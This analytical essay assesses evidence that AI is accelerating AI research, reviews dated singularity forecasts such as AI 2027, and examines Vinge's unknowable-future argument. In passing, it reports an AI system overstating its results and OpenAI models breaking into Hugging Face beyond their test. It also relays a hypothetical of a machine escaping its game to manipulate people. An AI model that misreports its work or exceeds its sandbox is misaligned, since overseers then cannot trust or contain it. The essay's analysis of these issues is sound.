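AI systems that struggle to invent a training method have made major discoveries in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time under a smooth outside force. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

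Results like these are strong evidence that AI can do more than recombine what people already know. Why, then, is it so much worse at inventing training methods?

Much of the answer is probably how hard it is to check results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, which Li and colleagues describe as falling into 372 groups of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It therefore made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, which is a very good rate for open problems. The failures did little harm. Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to spend a week reading a proof that Lean rejects.

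Errors were harder to catch in work that no computer had checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and the collection's maintainers warn that other results without a Lean version could have problems.

AI researchers can usually find out whether a training method works only by training a model with it. If a trial costs $10,000 and one idea in eleven works, each success costs about $110,000, even if every trial gives a clear answer. Many trials don't, because a method can look good by chance, benefit from a flaw in the test, or work on a small model and fail on a large one, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's agents. A system that overstates its results, as Epoch AI's did, adds to the cost because someone has to repeat its work before relying on it.

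AI does best in parts of AI research that resemble mathematics in this respect. In Anthropic's optimisation test, for example, a computer can confirm within minutes that the new code gives the right output and runs faster. But easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's agents also had a measurable goal and could test their methods as they went.

The mathematical results are also weak evidence of whether AI can choose its own questions. OpenAI gave its model a list of problems, and mathematicians had spent decades deciding which of them were worth solving. A large part of the skill in AI research is finding a question whose answer will make the next model better.

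### Is AI improving faster?

None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion unless AI itself starts to improve faster. Researchers usually check for this by tracking scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for testing models. But any single benchmark quickly becomes too easy to measure further progress. For example, scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in real software, rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years.

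Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied it about a week later.

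Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and Epoch AI judged the score ahead of the trend. But a single record can't establish a new trend, because companies release models at irregular intervals and scores rise in jumps. The scale is also a statistical construction without a natural unit, so, as with chess ratings, a straight line on the index need not mean that AI's usefulness to research grows at a steady rate.

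METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. For tasks that a model completes half the time, Anthropic reports that the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. It gives three examples from its own models:

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | about 4 minutes |
| A year later | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 1.5 hours |
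| A year after that | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The last two rows do imply a doubling every four months, but the first two imply one every 2.7 months, so these three models improved more slowly in the second year than in the first. The measurements for individual models are rough, and three models can't overturn a trend that METR estimated from many, but they show how easily the choice of starting point can affect whether progress appears to accelerate.

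METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. To build longer tasks, it has to find people to do them and time their work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A success rate of one half is more useful for bug fixes, where an engineer can discard a failed attempt in seconds, than for the largest training runs, because a laboratory can't casually discard half of them.

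All such trends lag behind events, as METR (2026) observed in July, because nobody can measure a capability until some model has it. They also don't show what caused the improvement, which might have come from a company hiring more people or buying more chips.

The best attempt to answer both questions is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

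METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The central estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

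When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and so overstate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. They may well, but outsiders can't test those models. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

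METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and stresses that this is a guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. This fits the view of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that better algorithms have driven most recent progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would run at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times the old one, the same calculation shows AI making progress about 1.3 times as fast.

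At Anthropic, engineers add eight times as much code, researchers think they produce four times as much, and models improve perhaps twice as fast. The figures cover different periods, so their ratios would be misleading, but their order is consistent with AI speeding up some parts of research much more than others. Even so, a factor of 1.7 is higher than many people expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

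By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI had automated some components. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and more investment in the organisation. About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

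The two statements can both be true if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. The article describes self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which it could do on a large scale without making the whole process much faster. The audiences may explain some of the remaining tension, since slow progress is reassuring in a safety report, while talk of self-improvement makes the company sound like a leader in an interview about a faster launch schedule. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment backed by data, although the company was assessing its own risks.

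Anthropic's safety rules include an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by July 15, 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But a company that advertises how much its AI speeds up research also has a reason to set a high threshold for calling that speedup dangerous.

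Google and Anthropic could both be right about themselves, since one laboratory may use AI better than the other, or the two may have faced different bottlenecks. But if AI has sped up progress at one leading company and not at another, the effect isn't yet general across AI research.

If the multiplier stays at 1.7, progress is faster, but runaway progress would require the multiplier to keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

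Outsiders may need a while to tell whether AI software is improving at a rising rate or a steady one. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer, who sees each one as it arrives, would need to tell the difference. With the values that gave an explosion in about seventeen months, and a 5 percent chance of error in either direction, the formula gives about 130 improvements if each makes AI software 1 percent better. Those would take six or seven months to arrive. If each improvement is 10 percent, the observer needs only about 29, but they take eleven months. The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research. If people still did much of it, the acceleration would be weaker and take longer to detect. Real observers also see only a few model releases a year, not every improvement.

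## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

Outsiders may need most of a year of good data to tell whether runaway AI progress has begun, but many people have forecast a date for it. A date alone is hard to check, so a good forecast also defines the event, gives its probability by several dates, and specifies how to confirm that it has happened.

Ray Kurzweil has made one forecast that comes close to this standard, lacking only a spread of probabilities. In 2002, he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The bet requires three judges to each interview every candidate for two hours, so the five-minute versions that language models have already passed don't count.

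The definition of the event matters most, because one person can hold very different dates for different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund on October 17, 2026 that "the singularity is here". *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) explains that he means AI has begun to speed up scientific progress as a whole. In May, in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he had given a 60 percent or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no people involved. The two statements are compatible, but someone who heard only the word "singularity" could get Clark's date for an intelligence explosion wrong by two years.

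### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In the 1965 paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good wrote that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. The forecast was good for its time because it gave a range, although it didn't give a probability. The same essay also claimed that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Nobody had created it by then, but whether they had the means is arguable, since the AI of 2026 descends directly from the AI of 2023.

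Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, so neither forecast is due yet. He has kept to 2029 since the 1990s, while Mo Gawdat has changed his date for machines overtaking people several times. For most of that time, many AI researchers thought Kurzweil's date was absurdly early. Several forecasters below now expect human-level AI sooner than he does.

People disagree about whether Kurzweil's record is a reason to trust him. In 2010, he graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 86 percent of them as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions independently, and they rated fewer than half as true or mostly true. They judged his predictions for 2019 more harshly, rating more than half as false. Part of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' seems to come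 from whether a technology counts when it exists but few people use it. Kurzweil has been much better at forecasting what computers can do than how people will use them. Some of his predictions fail on any reading, such as the one that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer.

Armstrong also worked with Kaj Sotala on the best-known study of old AI forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs, and failed predictions looked much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala did not find support for the popular theory that forecasters like Kurzweil tend to predict AI just in time to save their own lives. They thought experts did badly because good judgment depends on quick feedback about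 mistakes, which forecasters of human-level AI had never had.

That record is a reason to distrust confident dates, including late ones. It is weaker evidence against today's forecasts, because many of them cover the next three years rather than the next twenty, and they extrapolate from measurements that nobody had in 2012.

### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. They asked when there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they asked the same question about every occupation. The table gives the median answers.

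| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly moved between the first two surveys, which were six years apart, then moved 13 years earlier in the third survey a year later. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. If researchers had been following a steady trend, their answers shouldn't have jumped, so the jump suggests that the technology surprised them.

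In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and her colleagues predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, attribute the later date to the fact that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and her colleagues had told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The more likely explanation is that respondents pictured surgeons and plumbers when they read "occupation" and something smaller when they read "task".

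The form of the question also affects the forecast date. Some respondents gave the year in which the probability would reach 50 percent, and others gave the probability for a particular year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing effects can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as much as the date changed between 2022 and 2023.

As of early 2026, the 2023 survey was the most recent large one. Its respondents answered before AI had solved any famous open problem in mathematics, so its forecast of 2047 is now mostly of historical interest. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can enter and later revise a prediction, estimates for AGI have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025.

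Forecasts about the next year are less dramatic, but people can check them. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025. It reached 81 percent. They also expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to be about half what it turned out to be. Because they were too optimistic about the benchmark but too pessimistic about revenue, it is hard to call them biased in either direction.

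Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then moves on to AI research. They disagreed about how long this would take and how fast progress would be afterwards. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

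Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weaker evidence about the views of AI researchers as a whole than it seems, because of how the participants were recruited. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and asked participants to recommend others who had thought deeply about the subject. People who think a question is silly rarely write papers about it or spend an hour discussing it. The split between companies and academia is more informative, because both groups went through the same kind of selection.

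### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed of the recent forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

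Many readers took the title of "AI 2027" as a best guess of when AGI would arrive. Seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance that AGI has arrived first passes 50 percent.

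In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. He also describes a trade-off between detail and accuracy, since every specific event in a story makes the whole story less likely. His own median for an AI that codes better than the best people was 2030.

The detail did make the scenario checkable. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its first nine months with events, they found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75 percent as more data came in. Some of the individual results:

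- The best score on SWE-bench was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, and it rose to 74.5.
- OpenAI's annual revenue was supposed to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.
- A leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.

The grade depends heavily on the averaging method. The mean across individual predictions, rather than categories, is 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The graph of coding time horizons that Lifland and Kokotajlo published with the scenario also contained an error. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in the model they had meant to show. Few forecasters are as open about their record as these two, who point all this out themselves.

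In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario's 2026 predictions in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the actual pace of progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. The early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", holds up well, but the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", mostly does not. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges its AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, and there was no sign of either. The scenario was about right on the gap between the countries. It put the best Chinese models six months behind, and one analysis puts them about four months behind, which the authors suspect is too small.

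AI 2027 also describes OpenBrain as secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by this point. The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is that secure, because neither is secure against its own AI agents. They say their largest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey question they had chosen. The August grades also leave out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. This makes the rise from 65 percent harder to interpret.

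They also kept changing their forecasts while they graded the scenario. They now use several milestones in place of "AGI". An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would likewise choose over the best human researchers. The last milestone is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These definitions are precise but hard to check, since no company will ever have to choose between the AI and its human staff.

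| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for AGI, median later | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April |
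| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Besides the change of milestone, the authors realised in August that only some of them had been allowing for government intervention. Since then, all their forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects regulation, a war over Taiwan or a collapse in investment has reason to use later dates.

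AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the spring revision mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to shorten the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80 percent reliability, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. This change saves about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the four-month doubling time he assumed, so his impression of the model accounts for a sizeable part of the revision.

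In August, the forecasters switched to a simpler measure, how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assume that this number minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the number minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. The number minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how the date depends on the inputs. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and the last row assumes that Anthropic's staff surveys are accurate.

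| Speedup of coding now | Doubling time of the excess | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |

All three rows use the same method, and nobody has measured the present speedup well enough to choose between them. Kokotajlo found it striking that extrapolating time horizons, coding speedups and revenue gave him basically the same answer. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

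They also adjust their model's forecasts. Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60 percent. He also lowered the figure for January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent, which leaves a one-in-five chance that even this first milestone is more than eight years away.

### The November forecasts

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues within days. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates from the assessment that AI makes progress at the company 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

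They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs in which the speedup reaches 1.7 by November 2026. That date moves later when they also require the speedup to be only 1.2 in May.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speedup this large by November at under 4 percent. With a result that improbable, the model is probably at fault, and the authors list possible faults without settling on one. The measurement could also be off, since METR gave a wide range and outsiders can't see most of its best evidence. The forecast moved by a year or more because of one report on one company, so it could easily move back.

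Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Better algorithms are only one source of progress, she argues, so if overall progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if computing and labour matter equally, the labour supply must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve. If the speedup keeps compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

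She calls the calculation naive herself, and it is sensitive to its assumptions. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the same speedup in algorithms requires 8 to 27 times as much labour, which makes the agreement with the staff's figure of twelve look more like luck. The extrapolation also depends on research effort continuing to grow faster than ideas get harder to find, which is the unsettled question about the returns ratio.

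### Clark, OpenAI and Anthropic

Clark put the probability at 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He did not expect the event in 2026, although he thought a small model might train its own successor within a year or two. His forecast is one of the better ones by an insider because it includes two dates, two probabilities and a definition. The definition is imprecise, though, because until a system builds its successor, people can disagree about whether one "could plausibly" do so.

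Clark based the forecast on public benchmarks. One, PostTrainBench, measures how well an AI agent can turn a raw language model into a useful one. The best agents scored 25 to 28 percent in April, compared with 51 percent for versions made by researchers at leading companies. In MLE-Bench, a set of data-science competitions, the best score rose from 17 to 64 percent in sixteen months. Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall pattern.

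He also thought in May that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas. The standard example of machine creativity was still "Move 37", a surprising move that the program AlphaGo played against a Go champion in 2016, and he counted this as weak evidence against his forecast. The autumn's mathematical proofs have largely removed that reason for doubt, but the doubt about AI research itself remains, because agents were still struggling to invent a training method in October.

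OpenAI has set targets rather than made forecasts. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first target on time, which is a reasonable claim if an intern is someone who still needs supervision, and that it is making strong progress toward the second. A company can work toward its own target and adjust what the target means, so outsiders learn less from its success than from a correct forecast by someone with no control over the result.

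Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is due first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says that more precision and interim milestones would have been better. It considers the prediction unlikely to come true. With a few months left, AI fits Amodei's description in mathematics but not clearly in most other fields. Without interim milestones, Anthropic and Redwood may both be able to say they were right.

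### Forecasters who expect decades

Other well-informed people expect this to take much longer. In April 2025, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected AI to be able to do all remote work in about 2045. He doubted that better software could cause runaway progress without far more computing power, and he thought AI still lacked many abilities that people take for granted. In the same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that the largest economic effects would take decades, because organisations change slowly even when a technology is ready.

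Both arguments predate the results of 2026, which make Erdil's look weaker. Someone who expects a software explosion would predict a speedup of 1.7 at a company with limited computing power, though that result is also compatible with a speedup that soon levels off. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to test against recent events because they were mainly forecasting adoption, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show how fast hospitals reorganise. They could be right about the economy even if AI research is fully automated by 2028.

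### Which forecasts deserve weight

Sarma and colleagues compare expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. They judge the whole field immature, mostly because too few long-range forecasts have come due to show which forecasters are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the events they call 70 percent likely happen. The inputs they trust most are trends in computing power, the amounts investors are willing to risk, and the regular way models improve with scale. They would use the forecast dates as scenarios to prepare for, as military planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on its probability.

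They also think the case for earlier dates is stronger because surveys, markets and models have all moved in that direction. It is, but less so than if the three methods were independent. The people who answer surveys, bet on Metaculus and choose the inputs to models read the same announcements and use the same products. If a new AI model impresses them all too much, all three methods will be wrong in the same direction.

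RAND used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft of its review, with people directing and checking the work. This fits poorly with the review's own recommendation that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. RAND disclosed its use of the models, and there is no sign that it affected the conclusions.

So far, short-term extrapolations of a well-defined quantity have been the most accurate. Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue a year ahead have usually missed by a modest amount, or by a factor of about two. Surveys show how much experts disagree, but they are poor at giving a date because changing one word in the question can move the answer by decades. Detailed scenarios are almost certain to be wrong as a whole, but AI 2027 shows that they can be worth writing, because people can later check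 which parts failed and by how much.

Insiders' forecasts are harder to weigh. Insiders use models months before anyone else, and some have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. AI Futures Project gives a good reason to take their dates into account. If nobody at the leading companies thought automated coding was possible by 2029, that would be strong evidence against it, so the fact that some do must count a little in its favour. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job at an AI company and to stay there, which must explain part of the gap between company researchers' forecasts and those of academics.

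Their employers also gain from early dates, which attract investors, staff and the attention of governments. One way to allow for this is to consider what the company risks if a statement turns out to be wrong. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so it deserves more weight than a podcast remark, although lawyers also encourage companies to list every risk they can think of. Google's finding of no significant acceleration also deserves weight, because it did nothing to make the company look ahead of its rivals.

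What insiders report about a model's current abilities therefore deserves more weight than the dates they predict. Insiders know things about the present that outsiders don't, but when they make forecasts about 2028, they are extending the same trends as everyone else, with a few extra months of data.

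## Whether the future would become unknowable

People could know the date of the singularity without knowing what to expect from it. Vernor Vinge thought nobody could know what to expect, and one of the four senses of the word comes from his view, which he reached as a fiction writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reprints a passage in which he recalls trying to write about superhuman intelligence and getting a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

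### The argument and its premises

Vinge didn't set the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. People will create minds much more intelligent than their own.
2. Those minds will then decide most of what happens.
3. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being at least as intelligent.
4. Nobody who can't predict what those minds will do can predict how things will turn out.

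Premise 1 is what the dated forecasts are about, and premise 2 depends on whether people stay in control.

The argument for premise 3 is close to a proof. Anyone who could always foresee the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play just as well by copying them. So to build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves. Very simple games such as tic-tac-toe are an exception, because people already know how to play them perfectly and no machine can find a better move.

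Premise 4 is false as a general rule, and chess shows why.

### What a weak chess player can predict

A chess spectator can often predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. Suppose an amateur with an Elo rating of 1,200 plays a champion rated 2,800. A spectator who guesses the champion's move correctly one time in three has about one chance in 12 billion billion of predicting all 40 of the champion's moves in a game. Yet the rating gap corresponds to odds of 10,000 to one that the champion wins. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak spectator would guess the same move for either player in any given position, because the guess is just the move that looks best to the spectator, but could still predict that Kasparov will win.

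Arbital explains where that confidence comes from with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. A spectator estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities, so the spectator's forecast is the same for both programs. But a move the spectator thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, while Deep Blue would probably have found something the spectator missed. Knowing that a player is strong and trying to win tells the spectator something the probabilities don't include.

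A player's skill helps a spectator predict the outcome only if the spectator is right about what the player is trying to do. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend knows the way and wants him to catch his flight. If the friend had other plans, the first few turns might look the same. So people who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict a good deal about the outcome without foreseeing any of the steps, but they could be confidently wrong if they were mistaken about those goals. Vinge's argument doesn't show that the goals would be unknowable.

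Not knowing which outcomes are possible is worse. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't upset the board. The rules allow only a win, a loss or a draw. Nobody has a list of possible outcomes for the real world, where every game takes place. A machine that can't win at tic-tac-toe might, he suggests, turn its own circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did something a little like this when they found options outside their test.

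Yudkowsky also imagines showing people in the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution because they didn't know the facts that explain why an air conditioner works. A superintelligence that discovered new facts of this kind could put people today in the same position.

### Vinge's milder claim

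In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay, and the most common criticism concerned the claim that the future would become unknowable. Vinge answered with what he called a "mild form" of the claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in this version, and hardly anyone would, but it is much weaker than the claim that the future lies behind an opaque wall.

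Vinge still leaned toward the stronger claim. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death, he said a goldfish couldn't understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon, and that people would be in the same position with something smarter than themselves. Hanson had argued that any creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly, and Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. He even came to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

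The goldfish is a poor comparison because it has no theory of people, whereas people have theories of computation, economics and evolution that apply to many kinds of minds.

The strong claim also has a strange consequence, which Hanson raised on a mailing list in July 1998. He asked whether forecasts of 2098 made that day were really no more accurate than forecasts made in 1898. His correspondent answered, "Essentially, yes", because after a singularity only the laws of physics would safely rule anything out. Hanson replied that forecasters can do better without ruling anything out, as long as they give a higher probability to what actually happens. Someone in 1998 knew about computers, nuclear weapons and DNA, and it would be odd if none of that knowledge helped.

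### What might stay predictable

Physics limits every mind, but chaos would limit what a superintelligence could foresee more than what it could bring about. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so 12 bounces multiply it by about 244 million. That turns an error the size of an atom into one as large as a disk, and no intelligence could predict the ball's path much further. A superintelligence could still be very good at pinball, because a player can keep correcting the ball's course without knowing the whole path in advance.

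Building and testing also take time, as they do in the feedback loop of AI research, so a forecaster can be fairly sure that a new generation of chip factories won't appear in an afternoon. Vinge would have urged caution here, because he argued that people outpace natural selection by trying things out in their heads. Faster minds could run these simulations more quickly, which might make some physical tests unnecessary. Things that need no construction can also spread quickly. Vinge recalled that the Slammer computer worm had reached the vulnerable machines around the world in about 20 minutes.

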